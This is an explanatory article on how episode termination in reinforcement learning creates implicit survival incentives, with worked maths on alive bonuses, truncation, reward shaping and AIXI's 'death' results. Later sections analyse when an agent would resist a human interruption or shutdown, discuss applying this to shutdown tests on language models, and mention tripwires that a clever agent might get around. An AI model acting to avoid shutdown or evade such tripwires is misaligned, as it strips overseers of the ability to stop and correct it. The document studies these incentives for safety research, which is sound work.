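# Implicit survival incentives created by episode termination in reinforcement learning

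## Episodes, rewards and endings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number calculated after every action using a formula chosen by the designers. Training is usually divided into episodes. In each episode, the program acts in an environment until the run ends, then the environment resets and another run begins. By a common convention, the program receives no further reward for a run once it ends. If ordinary steps give a positive reward, the program can therefore collect more by avoiding endings, although nobody asked it to survive.

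### A robot that earns by staying upright

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot (torso, thigh, leg and foot, with three hinges between them) that moves in a two-dimensional world. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a comparison of different versions of the task, traces it to a 2011 paper by Erez and colleagues. A current version comes with Gymnasium, a software library of such environments, and the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation gives its rules. One step covers eight milliseconds of simulated time. At each step the program receives eleven numbers, which describe the robot's posture and velocities, and returns three, the torques at the hinges. It then gets the reward

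$$r = 1 + v_x - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $a$ is the vector of torques. The 1 is for being upright. If the torso sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the hopper counts as fallen and the episode ends. Otherwise the run stops after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds.

In the field's vocabulary, the program that picks the torques is the agent, the eleven numbers describe the state, the three torques are the action, and the rule that turns states into actions is the policy (these days usually a neural network). Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards from some step onwards with later rewards multiplied down:

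$$G_t = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}\,r_{t+n} = r_t + \gamma\,r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\,r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite when there is no fixed end, and it gives more weight to earlier rewards.

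The 1 in the reward formula matters more than it looks. A hopper that simply stands there earns about 1,000 over a full episode, or very nearly 100 after discounting at 0.99. A hopper that lunges forward at two metres per second earns 3 per step, but if it falls after 20 steps its discounted return is only about 55. Standing like a post beats the lunge. (Hopping steadily forward beats both, which is what the designers were after.)

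Trained agents do sometimes settle for standing still. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) trained a hopper with no discounting and no input for the time remaining, and the resulting policy actively stayed in place and collected the bonus. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which also gave its hopper +1 per step, notes that an agent can reach a certain score on the task just by standing balanced.

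### What comes after the end

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on. By convention, this value is zero after a fall. We can express this by stopping the sum of rewards at the last step of the episode, or by keeping the infinite sum and adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves, and where every reward is zero. Both methods give the same return. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses the absorbing state so that one notation covers both episodic tasks and tasks that never end.

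The absorbing state is the more useful picture, I think it is fair to say, because it makes plain that somebody chose the zero.

If that state gave a reward of $r_a$ per step, entering it would be worth $r_a/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_a = 1$, that is 100, the same as a hopper gets by standing still forever, so falling would lose it nothing. With the customary reward of zero, falling loses it the whole 100. This loss comes from the difference between the reward on ordinary steps and the zero reward afterwards, since the reward formula contains no penalty for falling.

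An agent can lose future reward without the episode ending. *Can we hop in general?* explains that in the DeepMind Control Suite's version of the task, a toppled hopper earns 0 but the episode continues. The agent can, at least in principle, get up and earn reward again, which termination would prevent.

### Termination and truncation

Hopper's two ways of stopping are different in kind. A fall belongs to the task. The 1,000-step limit does not: eight seconds in, the robot may be hopping along perfectly well, and more reward would have followed if the software had let it continue. The fall is a termination and the time limit a truncation, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* post explains why a learner has to treat them differently. Most algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means that they update the value estimate for one state with their own estimate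 for the next. The target of the update is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation,}\end{cases}$$

with $\hat v(s')$ the current estimate for the next state. A programmer who puts truncations in the top line by mistake makes the learner treat a healthy hopper's future as worthless.

The mistake was common. Older versions of the library reported a single flag, `done`, for both kinds of stop, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tutorial shows the faulty line that tended to result:

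```
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - done) * vf_next_state
```

In July 2022 the maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a method that estimates values with a neural network) and found that only one handled the difference correctly. Version 0.26 of the library replaced `done` with two separate flags.

Pardo and colleagues trained hoppers in runs of only 200 steps. Because they bootstrapped at each time limit, the resulting policy hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

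Sometimes, though, the time limit is part of the task. Reaching it then counts as a termination, and the agent needs the remaining time as an input. Given this input and a 300-step limit, the same researchers' hopper learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, in what they call a "photo finish". The reward still included the bonus for staying up, but the hopper would have fallen only after the episode ended, too late to reduce its reward.

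### Ways of learning

Value-based methods estimate the return that will follow each action in each state, then pick the action with the highest estimate. The standard example is Q-learning, where Q stands for the value of an action in a state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions the agent has tried more probable if their returns were better than expected. Many of these methods, including PPO, the algorithm in Pardo and colleagues' hopper experiments, also keep a value estimate to judge which returns are better than expected, so the zero value at an ending enters that estimate too.

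An on-policy method learns only from experience that the current policy has just produced. An off-policy method can also reuse older experience, typically from a store called a replay buffer. *ReBound* (2026), on agile driving, gives a recent statement of the off-policy Q-learning target,

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1-c_t)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the car has just crashed and 0 otherwise. A crash wipes out everything after the current reward, just as a fall does for the hopper.

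Both kinds of method normally work online, meaning that the agent keeps acting and collecting new experience while it learns. In offline learning there is only a fixed dataset, which somebody else's policy may have produced, and the learner cannot try anything out. (Off-policy and offline are easy to mix up. An off-policy agent may still be out gathering data.)

### Four incentives with similar names

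The word "survival" turns up all over this literature, attached to things with different causes.

The plainest survival incentive is the alive bonus, a positive reward that designers deliberately give for each step without failure. Hopper's reward of 1 per step is an alive bonus. So is the constant term in *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, which is included to discourage premature termination. Gymnasium calls the bonus a "healthy reward", and *Learning to Locomote* (2020) calls it a "survival bonus". *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) glosses "alive bonus" as "survival incentive", but that phrase is better kept for any feature of training that gives higher return to policies that avoid endings. Designers have good reason to include the bonus. In *Learning to Locomote*, a simulated walker without it had too much difficulty discovering even a basic gait.

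An implicit survival bonus arises, even if nobody intends it, whenever rewards are positive and the reward after termination is zero. The term comes from Kostrikov and colleagues' work on adversarial imitation learning. In that method, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. One popular reward formula is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output. Because $D$ is between 0 and 1, the reward is positive for every action. Kostrikov and colleagues wrote that such a reward "implicitly provides a survival bonus", because it always rewards the agent for staying out of absorbing states. This is harmful when the expert finishes a task quickly, since the agent can earn more reward by looping near the goal than by reaching it. They add that work on reward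 design from 1999 had already described this looping.

Negative rewards have the opposite effect. Under the alternative formula $\log D$, every step gives a negative reward, so the agent does best by ending the episode quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias and traces both problems to the implicit reward of zero after an episode ends. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two tasks for detecting these problems, which use the same three-state environment but give +1 for every step in one and −1 in the other.

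Under a completion incentive, an agent earns reward only for finishing the task, not for lasting longer, so an ending reduces its reward only if it comes before the task is done. One example is Queue of Cars, a toy problem from Pardo and colleagues. A car sits in slow traffic nine slots from its exit and earns a reward of 1 only on arrival. Staying in the queue moves it up a slot with probability 50%. Overtaking does so with probability 80%, but carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. With one slot to go and one step left, the car should overtake because that gives it the better chance of arriving. With plenty of time and little discounting, it should wait, because the queue will almost surely get it to the exit and a collision would forfeit the reward. Whether the best policy risks a crash therefore depends on the situation, even though the car never earns anything for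 staying on the road longer.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes a different effect. Offline algorithms are typically pessimistic. They cannot test an unfamiliar action, so they score it as though it would turn out badly. In the long run, this draws the agent towards situations that the dataset covers. The paper calls this tendency a "survival instinct", where "survival" means only staying in those situations. On some datasets, it kept simulated hoppers upright even when training used the true reward with its sign reversed, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the zero-value convention.

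For those runs, Li and colleagues also deleted the recorded falls from the data. If they had kept the falls as terminal states, a pessimistic agent could have fallen and still stayed within its data. Unlike an implicit survival bonus, which depends on how the learner values endings, the survival instinct depends on what the dataset contains.

### When a person ends the run

Whether a person with a stop button creates a survival incentive depends partly on how the training software records the stop. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues study episodes that an outside observer may cut short, such as when a passenger interrupts a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. If the software records the interruption as a termination, and ordinary steps give positive reward, the agent's return excludes any reward it would have received afterwards.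 If the agent's actions also affect the chance of a stop, a policy that provokes fewer stops will score higher. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at any early ending that the environment did not cause. If the software does this and the value estimates are accurate, the stop causes no such loss.

That establishes what the training signal rewards, but not what a trained agent will do, especially in situations its training did not include. How does the incentive affect agents that learn under it, and does it affect how they respond to being interrupted?

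## What the mathematics says about when avoiding an ending pays

The strength of an agent's incentive to avoid ending an episode depends on the reward per step, the discount factor and the time left in the episode. Calculating it takes little more than a geometric series.

### Adding the same amount to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant $c$ to the reward for every step and changes nothing else. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the return rises by

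$$c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}c \;=\; c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, adding $c=1$ to each reward raises the return of a ten-step episode by about 9.6, a hundred-step episode by about 63, and an endless episode by 100. If every episode has the same length, or if no episode ever ends, all policies gain equally and their ranking does not change. Otherwise the ranking can change. Suppose one policy finishes a job in ten steps for a return of 18, and another never finishes and has a return of 0. Adding 1 to each reward raises the first policy's return to about 27.6 and the second's to 100.

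A bonus for finishing can offset this, if it is big enough. Let the agent collect a bonus $B$ by ending the episode now, or wait $n$ steps at $c$ per step and then collect it. Waiting is worth

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^nB \;=\; \frac{c}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^n\left(B-\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

If $B$ exceeds $c/(1-\gamma)$, the bracket is positive and the best $n$ is zero. If $B$ is smaller, the bracket is negative, so a longer wait is always better and the best choice is never to finish. With the numbers above, the break-even bonus is 100, so an agent standing next to a goal worth 50 does best to stay where it is. At $\gamma=0.999$ the break-even bonus is 1,000, and without discounting no finite bonus is enough.

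A negative $c$ reverses the incentive and favors ending the episode, an effect called termination bias. At −1 per step, an endless episode is worth −100, so the agent does best to end it at once, even if doing so incurs a penalty of, say, 90.

Actions often only risk ending an episode. Gao (2021), in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* from the same series, points out that a discount factor of 0.9 could represent a 10% chance of not reaching the next state. If each step has a probability $\delta$ of ending the episode, the effective discount factor is $\gamma(1-\delta)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a 1% risk per step cuts the value of earning 1 per step from 100 to about 50. A policy with no risk of ending the episode is therefore better even if it earns only 0.51 per step.

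All of this comes from leaving one reward alone. The designer added $c$ to every reward except the zero in the absorbing state. If that state pays $c$ as well, an episode that ends after $T$ steps gains a further $\gamma^Tc/(1-\gamma)$, and the total gain is

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^T\frac{c}{1-\gamma}=\frac{c}{1-\gamma},$$

whatever $T$ is. Every policy gains the same amount, and the original ranking returns. (The imitation method of Kostrikov and colleagues learns the absorbing state's reward from demonstrations.)

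A constant reward per step can also arise without a designer adding it. One common way to learn a reward function is to ask people which of two short clips of an agent's behaviour they prefer, then fit rewards so that the preferred clip has the higher total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the two clips are equally long. Adding 1 to every step then raises both totals equally, so no number of comparisons can reveal the extra 1. The paper shows that when episodes from the same state can differ in length, this method may learn a reward function whose best policies are wrong. With an extra 1 per step, for instance, the best policy may be to avoid the goal.

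*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes a remedy for a closely related case. It continues each episode into an absorbing state whose reward is fixed at zero and includes those extra steps in the learning, so the constant is no longer arbitrary. The paper also suggests that the arbitrary constant may partly explain why researchers who learn rewards from preferences so often make all their episodes the same length.

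### A grid with two exits

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example in which the best policy changes completely as the reward per step rises. An agent starts at the bottom left of a grid four squares wide and three high, with an obstacle in one of the inner squares. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

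Every other square gives the same reward per step, −0.04 in the standard version, and there is no discounting. An agent that reaches the good exit after ten steps has a total of 0.6. Russell and Norvig then vary the reward per step:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | go straight to the nearest exit, even the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
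| −0.04 | take the long way round to +1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | reach +1 without ever risking −1 |
| above 0 | avoid both exits forever |

(Other policies, six by their count, are best for various ranges in between.)

The square beside the bad exit roughly explains the first threshold. It is one move from the bad exit and two from the good one. The good exit is worth 2 more, so without slips the extra move would be worthwhile unless the penalty per move were more than 2. Slips lower the threshold to a penalty of about 1.6.

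When the penalty per step is below 0.0221, the best policy is very cautious. An agent in the square beside the bad exit pushes directly away from it, into the obstacle, and usually stays put until a sideways slip moves it up or down. Walking towards the good exit instead would risk a slip into the −1, and that risk would lower the agent's expected return more than the penalties for the wasted steps do.

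When the reward per step is above zero, the agent behaves the same way in that square as it does when the reward is below zero, but for a different reason. With a negative step reward, it avoids the bad exit because of the −1 but still heads for the good exit when it can do so safely. With a positive step reward, it avoids the good exit too, because leaving would end a stream of positive rewards. To test for a survival incentive, one would therefore watch the agent near an ending with a positive reward, since almost any sensible policy avoids an ending with a negative one.

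The switch comes at exactly zero because the example has no discounting, so any positive reward per step adds up to infinity, which is more than the +1. With $\gamma=0.99$ the switch would come at 0.01, the value of $c$ at which $c/(1-\gamma)$ equals 1. Russell and Norvig call a policy that is not guaranteed to reach an ending "improper". They note that such policies can make the standard algorithms fail without discounting, which is one of their reasons for using discounting.

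When the reward per step is above zero, the best policy is also largely arbitrary. Gao's diagrams of the same grid show that the agent's direction matters only in the three squares from which it could end the episode.

Adding a constant to the reward only once per episode does not change the best policy. Hahsler's *MDP*, which works through the grid in code, attaches rewards to moves, while the older textbook version attaches them to squares. The move into an exit therefore earns only the exit's reward, and each path includes one fewer 0.04 penalty. This raises the value of every ordinary square by 0.04, from 0.705 to 0.745 for the start square, and leaves the best policy the same.

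### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers often add rewards to guide learning, since an agent rewarded only at the goal may take a very long time to reach it by chance. These added rewards can go wrong in much the same way as a constant reward. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but had not punished it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

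Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each state a score (higher nearer the goal, say), and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Moving to a better state earns a reward, and moving back costs it again.

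Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example without discounting. A cyclist on a row of four positions receives −1 for each move and +100 at the goal. Adding +3 for each move towards the goal lets the cyclist accumulate reward by moving back and forth, because one move forward and one back net +1. If the extra reward is instead the change in potential, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, the move back receives an extra −3 and the round trip nets −2, as it did without the extra reward.

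For the proof, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best return available after action $a$ in state $s$. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines $Q^*$, and rearranging, gives the corresponding equation for the task with the extra rewards. Each action in the new task is therefore worth $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The subtracted amount is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy.

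Endings need extra care here. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over an episode that runs from state $s_0$ to a final state $s_N$. Nearly everything cancels, and what is left is

$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions affect where and when the episode ends, so the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can change which policy is best. In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. With the extra rewards, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100+10\gamma$, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

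Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero at whichever state ends the episode. He had earlier suggested giving no extra reward for the last move, but this does not work, because the states just before the end can have misleading potentials too. (Klassen's cyclist gets away with a potential of 9 at its goal. Every path there has the same ending and there is no discounting, so the leftover term is the same for all of them.)

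He also applies the rule to episodes cut off by a time limit. This is correct if the learner counts nothing after the cutoff. If the learner bootstraps from the state at the cutoff, that state should keep its ordinary potential.

An alive bonus is a potential-based reward without its terminal term. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding $c$ to every reward is equivalent to using the constant potential $\Phi=c/(\gamma-1)$, since $\gamma\Phi-\Phi=c$. Grześ's rule requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, so the last move should earn an extra $0-\Phi=c/(1-\gamma)$. For the hopper at $\gamma=0.99$, this means a reward of 100 for falling over, which exactly offsets the discounted bonuses it loses by falling. Designers who include the bonus but omit this final reward change the task,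 usually on purpose, since few people want a robot to be indifferent to falling. Müller and Kudenko criticise an earlier analysis of constant shifts for overlooking this terminal condition.

### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) reaches the same zero in a different way. It studies AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

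Some of the programs behind those hypotheses stop producing predictions at some point, and no algorithm can reliably weed them out. As a result AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. The shortfall, after a history $h$ and an action $a$, is

$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a),$$

where $\nu(e\mid h,a)$ is the probability of receiving the observation and reward $e$. Martin and colleagues propose to read this shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. Death here means that nothing more arrives, and since the agent is only a rule for turning what has arrived into the next action, it does nothing more either.

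They prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, this definition is equivalent to an absorbing "death state" with zero reward. The proof constructs a second environment in which the missing probability goes to a special observation that repeats forever and gives zero reward. This adds terms to the expected return, but each is multiplied by zero, so every policy has the same value in both environments. The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, although nothing in the agent's definition assigns death a value. They argue that this also means an agent can deal with death effectively without explicitly representing it.

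Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and at least one action has a nonzero value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, because that action is worth zero and some other action is worth more. If rewards are always negative, the agent takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available, because living is worth less than zero. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. In the usual setting, where probabilities add up to 1, the same shift would not change the agent's behavior.

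These theorems apply only when termination is certain. An agent with positive rewards will still risk termination for a large enough reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment terminates before giving it. Rewards are discounted by half at each step, starting with the first. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. Action 2 would be better if its reward were more than 3.

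A shift can reverse the choice here without making any reward negative. If we subtract 0.75 from both rewards, action 1 gives a reward of 0.25 and action 2 gives 1.25. The safe policy is then worth 0.25 and the dangerous one about 0.42. The two policies tie if we subtract exactly 0.5. The theorems therefore don't imply that positive rewards always make the best policy cautious. How cautious it is depends on how far the rewards are above zero relative to the differences between them.

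Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, an agent that has to learn about its environment, becomes steadily more confident that it is safe, even when it is not. Each time it survives a risk, the evidence favours a hypothesis in which there was no risk. Only its own death would count against that hypothesis, and it cannot learn from that. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying on the course it is actually following goes to zero. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as stepping off a cliff, would kill it.

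Unlike AIXI, which has only one life, the hopper falls over repeatedly in training, and its value estimates reflect those falls. AIXI's overconfidence therefore does not carry over to agents that train in episodes.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose negative rewards as a safety measure. Some writers worry that a very capable agent would resist being switched off, and others have suggested tripwires, which are conditions that shut an agent down if it violates them. A sufficiently clever agent might find a way around a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would not need one, because it would have a reason to terminate itself as soon as it was able to, before it could improve itself much further.

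The paper acknowledges that the main difficulty is safety, since a death-seeking agent is itself dangerous and giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a serious design problem. The paper's theorem also implies that such an agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available, so it can do useful work only while no such action is available. The arrangement also depends on the sign of the rewards, which could change if someone added a constant to them for an unrelated reason.

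Hutter has since become more doubtful about interpreting missing probability as death. He and Wyeth write that they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. They think it just as natural to treat it as ignorance, with the missing probability belonging to some continuation that the agent's hypotheses fail to describe. When they calculate expected returns on that basis, they recover the standard value function as a special case. The equivalence with a zero-reward state is a theorem and still holds, but it is less certain that this state has anything to do with dying.

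### From an ideal agent to a trained network

A statement about the best policy describes the highest-scoring behaviour, but training can produce a lower-scoring one, as it did when the hoppers learned to stand still.

An experiment by Müller and Kudenko shows that learning speed can depend heavily on details the theorems don't cover, such as an agent's initial value estimates. They trained Q-learning agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid and used the true value of each state as the potential, which should be the best possible guidance of this kind. Agents whose initial estimates were all zero converged quickly, but those that started with all 1 or all −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps, even though the best policy was the same in every case.

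Handling endings correctly can itself interfere with learning. Müller and Kudenko's method shifts the potential in every state except terminal ones, where it must stay at zero, so the move into an ending can carry a large positive or negative extra reward. They warn that early in training this may send an agent towards any ending it has found, including bad ones, or keep it away from all endings, including the goal. The extra rewards don't change the best policy, but an agent that never explores near the goal may not learn that policy.

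Martin and colleagues also say that it would be naive to expect all agents to fit their sketch, since the computable agents that people actually build may behave differently. But the comparison of returns still applies to those agents. If a network in training tries two behaviours, and one makes the episode last longer under positive rewards, we can use the arithmetic above to work out which gets the higher return, and learning should favour that one. We can't use it to predict how the network will respond to an ending it never came near in training, or one that its actions could not affect.

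### When an interruption costs the most

The same arithmetic gives two predictions about timing. Suppose that an agent has $n$ steps left before a fixed end, and that an interruption now would count as a termination. If it earns $c$ per step, the interruption costs it

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma},$$

which shrinks as the end approaches, because there is less left to lose. If instead it earns a single reward $B$ at the end, and only if it succeeds, which happens with probability $p$, the interruption costs it

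$$\gamma^n\,p\,B.$$

This grows as the end approaches, because a closer reward is discounted less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example in which, at $\gamma=0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. The two costs below also use $\gamma=0.99$, with $c=1$ for one and $B=100$ and $p=0.8$ for the other.

| Steps left | Cost with 1 per step | Cost with 100 for success |
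|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4 | 29.3 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 72.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 79.2 |

The return an agent loses when it is interrupted is also the most it could give up to prevent the interruption and still break even. An agent with a per-step reward therefore has the most reason to avoid interruption early in the episode, while an agent with a completion incentive has the most reason just before it finishes.

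In the second case, the change in $p$ may well matter more than the discounting. If a job has ten stages, each with a 0.9 probability of success, the probability of completing it is 0.35 at the start and 0.9 when one stage remains. Even with no discounting, the expected reward lost to an interruption rises from 35 to 90. But if the job is going badly, $p$ falls, and an interruption loses little reward however close the deadline is.

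The same rise appears in Russell and Norvig's grid, which combines a penalty for each step with a reward for reaching the goal. The start square is worth 0.705 and the square next to the good exit is worth 0.918, so an agent forced to stop with no reward would lose more at the second square than at the first. Russell and Norvig also show that a deadline can change the best action. An agent three moves from the good exit must head straight for it if only three moves remain, but can take the safe route if a hundred remain.

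Plenty of tasks combine a positive reward per step with a reward for success. The two costs then add up to

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^n\left(pB-\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

which has the same form as the earlier formula for waiting. For a constant $p$, the cost grows towards the end if $pB$ is larger than $c/(1-\gamma)$ and shrinks if it is smaller. At one point per step and $\gamma=0.99$, the expected reward for success has to exceed 100 before the completion incentive sets the pattern.

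The prediction for per-step rewards also holds only if the learner treats the end of the episode as final. If the only limit is a truncation and the learner bootstraps there, it values every step as if the episode would never end, so an interruption at any step reduces its estimated return by $c/(1-\gamma)$. The agent must also be able to tell how much time is left, as Pardo and colleagues' diving hopper could.

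Under those conditions, when an agent resists interruption during a task is some evidence about which incentive is at work. Researchers can look for the same pattern in shutdown tests on language models. Resistance that rises towards the end of the task would count against a pure per-step bonus. Falling resistance would be harder to interpret, because a completion incentive can also produce it if the agent's chances of success are getting worse.

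## How a learner comes to avoid endings without representing survival

A learning rule can produce an agent that avoids endings even though nothing in the program represents survival. A world with one non-terminal state and two actions is enough to show this. The action End terminates the episode, Continue returns the agent to the same state, and each gives a reward of +1.

### Two actions, two numbers

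A Q-learning program stores one number for each action, its current estimate of the return. After each action it moves that number part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\alpha\,[\,y-Q(a)\,],$$

$$y_{\text{End}}=r,\qquad y_{\text{Continue}}=r+\gamma\max\{Q(\text{End}),\,Q(\text{Continue})\}.$$

Suppose the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.9, both estimates start at zero, and the learner updates End first in every round. In round one, the target for End is 1, so its estimate rises halfway, to 0.5. The target for Continue is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, so its estimate rises to 0.725. In round two, End rises to 0.75, the target for Continue becomes 1.675, and Continue rises to 1.2.

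In both rounds, the target for Continue used the estimate for End, because that was the larger of the two. Continue first took the lead because of the value of taking one more step and then ending the episode. From round three onwards, the target uses Continue's own estimate, so that estimate keeps rising.

| Round | End at +1 | Continue at +1 | End at −1 | Continue at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.725 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
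| 2 | 0.750 | 1.200 | −0.750 | −0.975 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.640 | −0.875 | −1.381 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 4.162 | −0.999 | −1.893 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 9.250 | −1.000 | −1.900 |
| Limit | 1 | 10 | −1 | −1.9 |

With a reward of −1 per step, the preference reverses. The value of Continue settles at −1.9 rather than −10 because the target uses the value of the better next action, which is now End. One unnecessary step lowers the return by 0.9.

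The program stores only those two estimates. It has no variable for death, the agent or how long an episode has lasted. The ending enters the calculation only as a term missing from End's target. Renaming the actions Left and Right would not change the arithmetic. If the software recorded End as a truncation and bootstrapped from the live state, both estimates would converge to 10 and the agent would not learn to prefer either action.

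### The same preference without stored values

A policy-gradient method can reach the same preference without estimating values at all. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the classic version, REINFORCE. The slides for Brunskill's *Lecture 6* (2026), from a Stanford course, give its update as

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,G_t,$$

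where $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability it gives to the action just taken. The gradient is the direction that makes this action more probable, and the return $G_t$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose the policy picks Continue half the time. End always gives a return of 1, while Continue gives 2.64 on average because further steps may follow. Both returns are positive, so each update makes the action just taken more probable, even if it was End, but the updates toward Continue are on average 2.64 times as large. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, Continue becomes more probable on average. In general, actions that come before longer, higher-reward stretches of an episode become more probable.

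The effect reinforces itself because the more often the policy picks Continue, the more return it loses by ending an episode. If it picks Continue with probability $p$, the gap between the average returns of continuing and ending is $0.9/(1-0.9p)$. This gap is 1.64 when $p$ is 0.5, 4.7 when $p$ is 0.9, and close to 9 when the policy almost always continues.

In practice, programmers usually subtract a baseline $b(s)$ from the return to make the updates less noisy. A common choice is the value of the state, which is 1.82 at $p=0.5$. End then scores −0.82 and Continue +0.82, so choosing End now makes End less probable. But the difference between the actions is what it was before:

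$$[Q(\text{Continue})-b]-[Q(\text{End})-b]=Q(\text{Continue})-Q(\text{End}).$$

The baseline's average effect on the policy is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always sum to 1:

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Subtracting a baseline lowers the return of every action in a state by the same amount, so the preference remains. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the return more for actions that lead to more steps, and it would remove the preference here because every reward would then be zero.

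### Why resets matter

Each round in the table includes an ending, so an agent with only one life could never reach round two. (The ideal agent that Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied could not learn from its own death for this reason.) Resets let an agent learn from endings as it does from other events. After many endings, its estimates already reflect how they affect its reward, so it does not have to predict the effect.

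The agent can also learn to avoid endings that are several steps away. Suppose there is a third action, Door, which gives a reward of +1 and leads to a room where the only possible action gives +1 and ends the episode. When the agent first goes through the door, it has no information about the room. After enough visits, the room's value settles at 1, Door's at 1.9 and Continue's at 10. The agent now avoids the door, even though going through it doesn't itself end the episode. It does this without planning ahead, because each update passes information back one step, and repeated updates carry the effect of the ending back to Door's value.

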